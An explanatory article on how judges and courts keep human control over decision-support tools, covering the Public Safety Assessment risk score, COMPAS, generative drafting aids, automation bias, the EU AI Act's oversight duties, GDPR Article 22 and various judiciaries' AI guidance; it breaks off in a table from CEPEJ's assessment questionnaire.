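# Human control over algorithmic tools in judicial decisions: what the requirements ask of judges and courts, and whether they work

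## What the tools do and what "informed" and "in control" mean

Courts in many countries use software to help judges decide cases. A program may estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing, summarise a case file or draft part of a judgment. As long as a human makes the decision, the software is a decision-support tool. Rules for such tools commonly require the judge to be informed about the tool and to stay in control of the decision.

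An early source of this wording is the *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018), adopted by the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ). CEPEJ is part of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. The last of the Charter's five principles is titled "under user control". When CEPEJ adopted the Charter, judges in the Council's 47 member states did not use predictive software in their daily work. According to Oberto's *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Activities* (2024), a CEPEJ resource centre had listed 92 AI systems in European justice by October 2024. Of these, 46 were meant for judges, including 14 classed as decision support or decision-making.

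### A risk score: the Public Safety Assessment

A risk assessment instrument is a formula that turns facts such as age and criminal record into a score for the chance of reoffending or missing court. Many American courts use one called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at bail hearings. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which gives courts guides and training for the tool. Four states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) use the PSA statewide.

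The PSA has nine factors, which court or jail staff can fill in from existing databases without interviewing anyone. A program adds up points for three outcomes: missing court, a new arrest before trial, and a new arrest for violence. The points come from logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor raises the odds of an outcome when the other factors stay the same. The developers rounded the odds ratios to make scoring easier, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019). Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the full public list of points:

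| Factor | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | none | 2 if 22 or younger | none |
| Current offence is violent | none | none | 2, plus 1 if the person is 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 for a conviction of either kind | 1 | 1 for a conviction of either kind |
| Earlier felony conviction | counted in the row above | 1 | counted in the row above |
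| Earlier violent conviction | none | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed hearing in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | none |
| Missed hearing longer ago | 1 | none | none |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | none | 2 | none |

Carter, an invented defendant, is 22. Police have arrested him for stealing a neighbour's bicycle while another charge was pending. He has one conviction for a misdemeanor (an offence less serious than a felony), has never served time and, according to the database, missed one hearing last year. The tool gives him 4 points for the risk that he will miss court: 1 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. It gives him 7 points for the risk of a new arrest: 2 for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing. He gets 2 points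 for the risk of a new violent arrest.

The program converts the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6. Carter's 4 points become a 4 and his 7 points become a 5. The violence total becomes a yes-or-no flag that appears only at 4 points or more, so Carter has none. Different totals can get the same score. People with 3 or 4 points for missing court both score 4 because the developers found no difference in how the two groups behaved, as Lovins and Magnuson (2026) explain in *Evidence to Move Forward*, a study of the PSA in Multnomah County, Oregon.

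The recommendation comes from a local grid, the release conditions matrix, which assigns a presumptive level of release to each pair of scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains that judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and other local officials draw up the matrix together, and that it applies only once a judge has decided to release the person. On the Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, Carter is at Level 2 of 3, with reminders of court dates, check-ins by phone and any conditions that suit the case. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts the same pair of scores at Risk Level 4 of 5. If he scored 4 on both scales, he would drop to the lowest level in Calaveras but stay at Level 4 in New Orleans. Both places use the same scoring formula,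 so the levels differ only because of local policy, and a judge who reads "Level 4" as a measurement of Carter has misunderstood the tool.

The Calaveras sheet gives people with Carter's scores a 73% likelihood of appearing in court and a 55% likelihood of staying free of arrest. These are rates for groups, and Lovins and Magnuson warn that the tool gives no actual probability for a single person. The rates also differ between places. In Multnomah County, about 30% of people with a new-arrest score of 5 were back in jail on a new charge before their case closed, compared with the 45% new-arrest rate that the Calaveras sheet implies. Part of that gap may exist because Lovins and Magnuson did not count arrests that didn't end in a jail booking.

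They also measured how well the scores sort people, using 7,077 assessments. In a randomly chosen pair of one person who missed court and one who did not, the person who missed court had the higher score about 63% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. For new arrests the figure was 66%, and among people charged with felonies both figures were just below 60%. For the violence flag it was 52%. About 10% of flagged people had a new violent arrest, compared with 6% of the rest, so the flag was wrong for about nine in ten of the people it flagged. Multnomah County had already decided to leave the flag out of the report judges see.

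Under the tool's terms of use, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) requires courts to list the person's result on all nine factors in that report and to show the three scores separately. In *Best Practices in Pretrial* (2021), the organisation also tells courts to avoid colours in the matrix, "esp. orange or red", presumably because a red box would sway a judge more than the number in it justifies.

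### Sentencing aids

The best-known risk tool at sentencing is COMPAS, which a private American company developed. According to the Charter, the program draws on 137 questions, which the defendant answers or staff fill in from criminal records. Topics include criminal and family history, trouble paying bills, and whether there is a telephone at home. The judge receives a rating from 1 (low risk) to 10 (high risk) and may treat it as one consideration among several.

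Using COMPAS at sentencing differs from using the PSA at bail in two ways. First, a judge can check Carter's bail score against a public table in a minute, whereas the company behind COMPAS has published little about how it produces its ratings. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on risk tools in criminal courts, reports that outside researchers have had to reconstruct the method, which looks like a fairly simple weighted sum. Second, the chance of a missed hearing or a new arrest is close to the legal question at a bail hearing, but a sentence also has to reflect guilt, deterrence and the prospects of rehabilitation, and a reoffending score of 7 out of 10 does not translate into a number of months.

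The accuracy of sentencing tools varies considerably. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of nine such tools in which the same sorting measure ranged from 57% to 75% in studies of more than 500 people. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. COMPAS's developer denied that the tool was biased, and researchers still disagree about which measure of fairness should count.

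In an appendix that ranks the uses of AI in courts, CEPEJ put the profiling of individuals in criminal cases in the lowest category, for uses that courts should consider only "with the most extreme reservations".

### Generative assistants

Generative AI writes text on request. Courts use it mainly for legal research, summaries and drafts. In a later paper, CEPEJ describes drafting aids and search tools that let a judge explore case law in ordinary language, and says they make legal work more precise and exhaustive.

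The judge gets a list of precedents, a two-page summary of a long file or a draft paragraph on costs instead of a number. Errors are harder to see in this kind of output. The text may contain a hallucination, which is false content stated as fact, such as a case that does not exist. A summary can be correct in every sentence and still leave out the argument that should have decided the case. The text also has no equivalent of the PSA's nine answers, which a lawyer can go through one by one.

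In 2018, CEPEJ listed better case-law search among the uses to encourage, but at that time this meant software for finding and linking existing documents. A court may also no longer know which tools its judges and staff use. Oberto notes that some have started using general-purpose services such as ChatGPT on their own, without a licence negotiated by their court.

### What Principle 5 asks for

Under Principle 5, AI should increase the user's autonomy and not restrict it. Professionals in the justice system should be able "at any moment" to review the judicial decisions and the data behind a result, and should remain free not to follow that result in light of the specific features of the case.

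The next part is mainly about litigants, who must be told in clear language whether the tool's solution is binding, what other options they have, and that they have a right to legal advice and to a court. They must also be told about any earlier processing of their case by AI, and they have the right to object so that a court hears the case directly. The right to object suits an online service that settles small claims better than it suits a bail hearing, where Carter is already in front of a judge. The Charter leaves open whether he could insist that the judge put the score aside. The principle ends by calling for computer literacy programmes for users and for debates that involve the legal professions.

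"User" therefore means the judge in some sentences and the litigant in others. In a note published with the Charter, CEPEJ (2018) was more direct about judges, saying they should be able to go back to the decisions and data behind a result and keep "the possibility of departing" from it. The principle is soft law, meaning it has no legal force of its own, and CEPEJ has since turned it into an Assessment Tool for courts. For a judge, the principle amounts to three demands.

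At the most basic level, the judge has to know that a tool was used in the case and whether its output is binding. A tool's use is easy to spot when a report is titled "Public Safety Assessment", but harder to spot when a clerk hands over a research memo without mentioning that a chatbot wrote half of it.

Understanding goes further and means knowing what the tool does and how it errs. In Carter's case, the judge should know that the score of 5 comes from age, a pending charge, a conviction and a missed hearing, that it describes a group, and that local policy sets the level beside it. Understanding also includes the right to review the data, which is easy with the PSA but much harder with COMPAS. With a language model, the judge can check the sources it cites but has no practical way to retrace how the training data produced a sentence in its output. A judge or staff member who meets these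 first two demands and also knows that the output is not binding is an informed user.

The remaining demand is freedom to depart, or user control, which means that judges must really be able to ignore, question, correct or reject the output. (The EU's AI Act uses a wider term, human oversight, for people who supervise a system and can override or stop it.) Every tool described here is already formally advisory, but that may not give judges this ability in practice. In the study that accompanies the Charter, the French judge Xavier Ronsin and the computer scientist Vasileios Lampos explain that a judge who goes against a prediction takes on more responsibility if things turn out badly. They think it realistic that judges would avoid that burden, especially where voters can remove them or they face personal liability.

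Local policy can add to the pressure. In its guide to the matrix, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research advises jurisdictions to limit the types of situation that justify an exception, since too many would make decisions inconsistent again. It also tells judges to weigh the charge, the lawyers' information and the person's circumstances, so they can still use their own judgment. But the point of a matrix is consistency, and every departure reduces it. A court that wants both consistency and individual judgment has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

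### Why a human judge decides at all

The argument against letting the matrix determine a court's decision starts from Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which entitles a person facing a criminal charge to a fair and public hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal.

Independence means that nobody puts pressure on the judge, and statistics can be a form of pressure. Ronsin and Lampos worry that a norm computed from the majority of past decisions would put indirect pressure on judges, and that a government might monitor those who depart from it. For this reason, CEPEJ rejects tools that present a judge with the mass of colleagues' decisions and claim to determine the next one. It objects that a large number of decisions "cannot add to or act in place of the law".

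In a fair hearing, each side can respond to what the court relies on. Carter can dispute the missed hearing, and a judge can change her mind in response. Ronsin and Lampos would also let a defendant contest the algorithm's scientific validity and the weight it gives each element. They add that prediction cannot answer some questions. In their example, a judge knows that a woman may reoffend but grants her bail because she is a mother who protects her children. The algorithm might estimate the risk more accurately than the judge, but it cannot weigh that risk against the children's need for her.

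A judge gives reasons for a decision by applying law to facts, and a higher court can examine those reasons and reverse the decision. A total of 7 points explains how the program arrived at a 5, but not why Carter should have to phone in.

Courts bought these tools because human judgment has its own problems. Lovins and Magnuson note that judges weigh the same factors so differently that people with similar records get different conditions in the same courthouse. They also cite research in which risk instruments predict more accurately than professional judgment alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find the comparisons between tools and humans more mixed. They add that a tool that outperforms judges on its own may still fail to improve decisions when judges receive its output as advice. Whether it improves them depends on how the judge uses the score.

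### How a judge can go wrong with a score

In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, Y is the outcome, such as a new arrest. The tool's prediction is f(X), where X is the recorded facts, here the nine factors. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information that the tool has no field for and ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or things that catch the judge's attention but predict little. A judge improves on the score by using U and does worse by reacting to ε. U and ε are hard to tell apart in a courtroom. For example, the paper lists expressions of remorse under U and demeanour under ε, but demeanour is much of the evidence a judge has of whether remorse is sincere.

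Suppose Carter is in a court that uses the Calaveras matrix, the missed hearing belongs to another man with the same name, and the defence lawyer gives the judge the file that proves it. Without that entry, Carter has 2 points for the risk of missing court and 6 for the risk of a new arrest. These convert to scores of 3 and 4, which move him from Level 2 to Level 1. If the judge still orders Level 2 because the report recommends it, she shows automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information should have led to a different decision. Psychologists call this form an error of commission.

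Automation bias can also lead to errors of omission, which are harder to notice. Suppose the neighbour has told the prosecutor that Carter threatened to hurt him over the bicycle. The PSA has no field for threats. The judge sees no violence flag, does not ask, and releases Carter without an order to stay away from the neighbour. The score was correct and she followed it correctly, but she wrongly assumed that the PSA's factors covered everything worth knowing. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU, 2026) lists automation bias as a risk in the AI charter it adopted for itself, and fears that over-reliance could stop case law from developing.

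Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Here the nine answers are right and nothing else in the file matters, but the judge distrusts formulas. She relies on ε instead of X, ordering an electronic tag because she thinks Carter looks insolent.

Anchoring happens when a number or draft seen first influences a later judgment, and it can affect someone who does not trust the tool at all. Suppose the judge read the 5 before the hearing and accepts the lawyer's correction at once. If she had never seen the number, she would have released Carter with only court reminders. Because she saw it, she adds a weekly phone call to be safe. A generated draft can also anchor a judge who corrects every sentence but never reconsiders the result.

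Any decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. Dropping to Level 1 because of the namesake's file and ordering the electronic tag are both overrides, and a table of override rates doesn't distinguish between them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that, in the field, judges often override risk tools and the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. These findings are hard to interpret because judges may be catching errors or ignoring good advice, and there is little evidence to show which.

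The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the tool when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. The outcome of a single case will not show whether a judge did this. Around seven in ten people with a new-arrest score of 5 in Multnomah County had no new jail booking, so releasing such a person will usually turn out fine and sometimes end in an arrest, whether the decision was sound or careless. Someone reviewing Carter's hearing can check whether the nine answers were correct, whether the judge looked for anything the tool has no field for, and whether her reasons for following or departing from the recommendation were sound given what she knew that day.

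## Finding out which legal duties bind a court

A court that uses a decision-support tool may owe duties under AI legislation, data-protection law and the guidance of its own judiciary. For each text, it needs to know who bears the duty (the company that built the tool, the court or the individual judge), what that party must do, whether the text is legally binding, and what happens after a breach. Courts in the European Union have a lot to work through because EU legislation is very detailed.

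### Which tools the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act is a 2024 EU regulation that applies directly in all member states. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026. The Act splits duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. A court that buys a tool is a deployer, and one that builds its own is also a provider. Most of the duties concern "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk.

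Point 8 of the annex covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to the facts. It also covers systems that others, such as a court-appointed expert, use on the authority's behalf, but not those that the parties' lawyers use. According to Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, such tools can support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

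The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this wording to particular court tools. In a companion document, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Point 8 says "and" between interpreting the law and applying it, but the Commission reads this as "or", so a tool needs to help with only one of the two to be covered. On a literal reading, an assistant that interprets statutes but does not help apply them to the facts of a case would not be classed as high-risk. The CJEU may have to decide which reading is correct.

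| Tool | Commission's view | What could make it high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts judgments or the reasoning in them | High-risk | Already high-risk |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case | High-risk | Already high-risk |
| Searches a public case-law database and summarises published decisions | Covered but exempt | Drawing legal conclusions from what it finds |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Covered but exempt | Recommending whether a claim is admissible |
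| Finds factual questions that a judge's finished draft leaves open | Covered but exempt | Suggesting how to answer them |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside point 8 | Selecting or summarising the key arguments |
| Assigns cases by specialism and workload | Outside point 8 | Assessing whether the court has jurisdiction |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Outside point 8 | Evaluating the evidence |

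The last line of the table is debatable, because choosing which events to include in a chronology is a judgment about relevance. The Commission places chronologies outside the high-risk class on the ground that they only organise material. A judge who works from a timeline that omits a phone call can make the same error of omission as the judge who never asked about Carter's threat.

Under Article 6 of the Act, a provider can claim an exemption if the tool performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already completed, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A provider can also claim one for a tool that detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, provided the tool is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The provider of a program that flags judges who depart from their colleagues' practice might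 try to claim this last exemption, although the study accompanying CEPEJ's Charter warned that such monitoring could threaten judicial independence. A tool that profiles people cannot be exempted.

A provider cannot avoid the high-risk label by requiring a judge to approve every output, because the European Commission treats human oversight as a condition for using a high-risk tool. A tool that recommends whether a claim is admissible remains high-risk even if court staff review each recommendation. Human involvement affects the classification only where it helps to show that the tool's own task is narrow or preparatory.

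The provider is the first to assess whether its own tool is exempt, and it has an obvious interest in finding that it is. The European Parliament and Council simplified the registration of exempt systems in 2026, but providers must still document their reasoning before the tool goes on sale, and national authorities can ask to see it. A court can also make seeing this documentation a condition of buying the tool.

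If Carter's hearing took place in the EU, his new-arrest score would probably come under a different heading, point 6 of the annex, which covers tools that assess the risk of offending or reoffending. The European Commission treats criminal courts as law enforcement authorities as well as judicial ones, and its examples for law enforcement include a risk assessment system for judges in criminal proceedings.

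The court would first have to check whether the tool is legal, because the Act bans systems that predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The court would also have to check whether the PSA is an AI system under the Act. The Act's definition requires software that infers how to produce its output, so a fixed table of points that a clerk could add up by hand might not qualify. If it doesn't, the Act's oversight duties would not apply to a score that affects the conditions of people's release, but all of them would apply to a tool that drafts judgments in minor rent disputes.

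General-purpose chatbots raise another problem, because classification depends on the purpose the provider declared, and a chatbot's maker may never have intended it for courts. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. Since the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then hand over technical documentation and information about known limitations, unless it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A court that sets up an ordinary chatbot to draft judgments could therefore become responsible for the design of a model it did not build and has no right to inspect. It is less clear whether one judge's private use of the chatbot would have this effect.

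### What Article 14 asks of the person in charge

Suppose a civil court buys an assistant that drafts judgments in tenancy disputes. This is a high-risk use. *Article 14*, in the text published by the European Commission, requires the provider to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the tool, specify measures for the court to take, or do both. Paragraph 4 then lists what the people in charge must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

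- (a) They must be able to understand the tool's capacities and limits and to monitor it for faults. The tenancy judge might need to know that the assistant calculates rent arrears reliably but often misreads clauses about repairs.
- (b) They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act considers a particular concern when a tool gives information or recommendations to a human who decides.
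- (c) They must be able to interpret the output correctly. With a draft, this means knowing that a confident sentence may have nothing behind it.
- (d) They must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the tool, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) They must be able to intervene in the tool's operation or halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. This matters more for a machine that runs continuously than for a draft, which the assistant has finished before the judge reads it. The court's administrators might still need it if the assistant started citing repealed statutes.

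Item (d) makes user control a legal requirement. The provider must supply a product whose output the judge can overrule in practice, not just state that the output is advisory. An assistant that locked its draft into the case-management system, or required a supervisor's approval before a judge could discard it, would have trouble meeting this requirement.

Item (b) requires much less. The judge must be able to stay aware of automation bias, but nobody has to show that judges resist it. A provider could argue that a notice above each draft is enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of this provision, criticises the Act for putting the duty mainly on providers when the design of a tool and the setting in which people use it both contribute to the bias. The provider of the tenancy assistant has no influence over how many drafts a judge has to read. The paper also finds the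 duty difficult to enforce. An inspector can check whether the assistant displays a warning, but would find it much harder to establish whether a judge was aware of the bias while reading her thirtieth draft of the day.

### What the court itself must do

Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use with every high-risk system. The instructions must cover the tool's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the measures for human oversight. A court that receives only marketing material lacks the information it needs to comply with its own duties.

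Those duties are mainly in *Article 26*, which is also in the European Commission's published text. The court must use the tool according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". In the tenancy court, the judge has the authority to reject a draft. A clerk who checks drafts before the judge sees them may not have that authority, and would then be the wrong person to assign oversight to.

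Local policies that discourage departures, such as the limits on exceptions to the American release matrix, could also conflict with the word "authority". A European court might go further and tell its judges to follow a high-risk tool in all but a few listed situations. The tool might then satisfy Article 14 because it has an override function, while the court might breach Article 26 because its judges are not free to use that function.

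Article 26 also requires the court to monitor how the tool works. If the court has reason to believe that the tool may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the supervising authority and suspend use. As a public authority, the court may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. It must also tell people that the system is being used on them, although different rules apply to law enforcement.

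The court has to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months seems too short if a judgment can still be appealed after that, since the logs may be the only record of what the assistant originally wrote.

The rule on input data requires a court that controls the data to make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. Inaccurate data can still be relevant. A record of missed hearings, for example, is relevant to the risk of missing court even when the entry under Carter's name belongs to another man. Carter would do better to challenge that mistake under data-protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate.

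Article 4 applies to all AI systems, including those that are not high-risk. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new text, nobody has to guarantee a specific level of literacy in any individual. The legislators explained that the earlier duty was a burden, especially for smaller companies, and did not suit every kind of organisation.

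A court that offers its judges a sensible course has probably complied with Article 4, even if some of them learn nothing from it. But the 2026 amendments did not change the standard in Article 26. Once that article applies, the people who oversee a high-risk tool must have the necessary competence, and attending a course doesn't prove that they have it.

### When the duties start and what follows a breach

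The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. The revised Article 4 has been in force since 27 July 2026, and the ban on certain kinds of crime prediction has applied since February 2025. So in December 2026, the tenancy court has to support its users' AI literacy, but the Act does not yet require it to put a competent person in charge of the assistant.

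If a high-risk system is already on the market before 2 December 2027, the new duties generally apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This extra time covers every copy of the same type and model, so a court could buy a new copy in 2029 of an assistant first sold in 2027 and still benefit. It may help less with generative tools, because vendors often replace the underlying model, and this may count as a significant change.

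Member states largely set the penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and can include warnings and non-monetary measures as well as fines. Each state decides how far fines can apply to its public authorities, so the company that sold the tenancy assistant may be fined for bad design even if the court that misused it is not. Supervisors must respect the independence of courts and may not interfere with their judicial work.

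None of this reverses the judgment against the tenant. The Act has no rule that invalidates a decision because the court breached Article 26. The tenant would have to appeal under national law and show why the breach matters there, for example because the judge never considered an argument that the draft had left out.

### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, already applies. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that legislation authorises with suitable safeguards. The GDPR covers civil courts. For criminal courts such as Carter's, a separate 2016 EU directive has a similar rule about decisions with adverse effects.

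The CJEU's judgment in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) makes it less safe for a court to assume that Article 22 is irrelevant as long as a judge signs the order. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. After a bank refused a loan to a person with a poor score, the person asked SCHUFA how it had processed the data. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision.

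In December 2023 the CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding about the loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's step counted as the decision. The agency could then say that it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

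The same reasoning could apply to a court that gets its scores from an outside body. Suppose judges ordered exactly the recommended level of release in 97 of 100 hearings. Carter's lawyer could argue that the program had made the decision and the judge had only announced it. The court could reply that, unlike a bank clerk, its judges heard each defendant and gave reasons.

The CJEU did not say what percentage counts as "drawing strongly", and the 97 cases would not settle the matter on their own, because a judge who checks all nine answers and agrees with the recommendation is counted the same way as one who copies it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's finding that judges often override risk tools would help a court defend itself only if its own judges did so too.

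SCHUFA concerned lending, so Carter's lawyer could argue from it, but it does not settle the rule for judges. Even if a court accepted the argument, national legislation might authorise the use of the score. Since data-protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial role, the question would most likely come up in an appeal. The EU may also change the rule. The law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation after the AI Act amendments had passed.

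### What judiciaries require of themselves

Many judiciaries have written their own rules, some of which are more detailed than the AI Act about what judges should do in their daily work. In its January 2026 charter, the CJEU committed to following the whole Act immediately, ahead of the official dates, as far as practically possible. Under the charter, judges remain "in full control" of judicial procedures, and AI systems may not be given responsibility for decisions. Users must check the accuracy and completeness of outputs "in each case" and report errors and even simple doubts.

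Anyone at the CJEU who passes unverified AI content to a colleague must also make sure it is labelled. This would cover a clerk's research memo that a chatbot partly wrote. The individual remains accountable for a finished document. The charter sets no penalty for a breach. It also does not mention overriding an AI output, although a judge who could not do so would hardly be in full control.

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) covers judges, clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff. The version of 8 October 2025 makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name. Judges need a basic understanding of a tool before they use it, must check its information before relying on it, and should talk to their staff about how the staff use AI. The guidance recommends against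 using AI for legal analysis or for research that the judge cannot verify independently. EIN, a British immigration-law information service, reproduces a further version dated 31 October.

Under the guidance, judges also "must always read the underlying documents". Reading a 900-page file as well as its two-page summary removes much of the time saved, but it directly protects against a summary that leaves out the decisive argument. The Act's awareness duty has no equivalent. But the English text is only guidance, and it sets no penalty for a judge who reads just the summary.

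A year later, the English Courts and Tribunals Judiciary added its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026. It is addressed to the senior judges and officials who decide which tools to adopt. They are to be "cautious but positive", with strict safeguards and robust testing. AI is to support judicial decision-making without replacing it. A judge who wants instructions on a particular draft would still use the 2025 guidance.

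The United States has no national equivalent of the AI Act. In July 2025, the Administrative Office of the US Courts sent federal courts interim guidance on AI. The guidance warns against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases, asks users to verify AI output, and encourages courts to adopt local policies. Some duties also come from case law. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court required warnings with COMPAS reports.

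State courts can be stricter. In October 2025, the New York court system adopted an interim policy on AI use that applies to all judges and nonjudicial employees. CADE's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use* reports that it covers official work on both personal devices and court equipment. Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* says that judges and staff must follow the policy. In that report, Judge Zayas says AI "is not designed to replace human judgment, discretion, or decision-making".

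Other judiciaries restrict which AI tools can be used or require a record of their use. The May 2026 guidelines of the Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia (2026) allow judges and staff to use only court-approved AI tools for case-related matters. The Philippine Supreme Court has adopted a framework for AI in the judiciary. According to the law firm Cruz Marcelo, a disclosure of AI use there must state the level of human control exercised and confirm that someone has preserved the output for later review. A reviewer can then compare the output with the judge's final text. Canada's guidelines are based on judges' exclusive responsibility for their decisions, as the law firm Torys explains in *AI will not be judging you*.

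Brazil has made some of these ideas binding. Resolution 615/2025 of its National Council of Justice, which oversees most of the country's courts, prohibits tools that do not allow human review or that make users completely dependent on the result. It also prohibits tools that predict crime or reoffending from people's traits or behaviour when the prediction forms part of the reasons for a judicial decision. Carter's new-arrest score would probably be unlawful there, but the AI Act might allow it with safeguards.

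In a December 2022 opinion, China's Supreme People's Court said that AI may not decide cases in place of a judge, that its results are only for reference, and that users can decline its help or stop using it at any time. But the opinion also promotes software that warns when a judgment deviates from those in similar cases. A judge who is free to stop using the AI may still have to explain to a superior why a warning appeared. The guidelines for courts from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, are voluntary.

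### Which texts let a judge depart from the output

The main texts differ on all four questions, and only some of them require that a judge be able to override the tool:

| Text | Who bears the duty | What they must do | Binding? | After a breach | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Design a tool that people can oversee | Yes, from December 2027 | National penalties | Required |
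| AI Act, Article 26 | Court | Put competent people with authority in charge, monitor the tool and suspend it if necessary | Yes, from December 2027 | National penalties, though perhaps no fines for courts | Implied by "authority" |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Provider and court | Support AI literacy | Yes, already | National penalties | Not covered |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whoever takes the automated decision, which can include the producer of a score | Avoid solely automated decisions unless an exception applies | Yes, already | Legal action by the person affected | Human intervention under some exceptions |
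| CJEU charter | The Court, its members and staff | Keep full control and check every output | Internal commitment | No penalty stated | Not mentioned |
| Courts and Tribunals Judiciary guidance | Judges and staff | Read the documents and check the output | Guidance | No penalty stated | Not mentioned |
| US federal interim guidance | Federal judges and staff | Verify output and keep core functions human | Guidance | No penalty of its own | Judge decides |
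| Brazil, Resolution 615/2025 | Courts | Avoid tools that prevent human review | Yes | Oversight by the National Council of Justice | Required |
| China, 2022 opinion | Courts and judges | Treat results as reference only | Policy of the highest court | Judge remains responsible | Users may refuse or stop |

A rule that the judge decides, as in the American federal guidance, settles who is responsible when something goes wrong, but it doesn't require anyone to make it practical for the judge to depart from a tool's output. Article 14 and the Brazilian resolution do require this, because they restrict which tools a provider may supply or a court may use. Without such a rule, a court could buy an assistant that makes drafts easy to approve but tedious to change, and still hold the judge responsible for the whole text.

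Even with a good override function, a judge needs time to use it. If the tenancy judge receives forty drafts to sign in one morning, she can reject any of them but may not be able to work out which ones she should reject. Her best argument under the AI Act would be that Article 26 requires the court to give her "the necessary support", which must include enough time to read the files.

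## Assessing a tool and choosing its tasks before use

Before a court buys or builds a decision-support tool, it has to decide whether the tool is fit for judicial use and which tasks judges may give it. For the first decision, European courts can use CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2023, revised June 2025), a voluntary questionnaire that turns the five principles of the 2018 Charter into questions about a particular system. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require a court to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before deploying it, as CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) notes.

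### How the questionnaire works

The officials who buy software for the courts, or the IT and project managers who supervise its development, fill in the form. They can also ask a vendor to complete it as part of a bid, then analyse the answers further or hold the vendor to them. CEPEJ recommends discussing the completed form in a supervisory group, but does not give a set role to the judges who will use the tool. Managers should fill in the form before the purchase or the start of development, and a court can repeat the exercise when the system changes.

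The first four of the 29 questions describe the system and its setting, and the rest follow the Charter's principles. Ten answers lead to the warning "you should reconsider deploying this AI system":

| Question | Answer that leads to the warning |
|---|---|
| 3. Is the problem clearly defined? | No |
| 4. Is the context of use clearly defined? | No |
| 9.2. Is a tool that cannot systematically give legal grounds meant to make decisions? | Yes |
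| 13.4.2. What causes a bias that could lead to discrimination? | Nobody can identify the cause |
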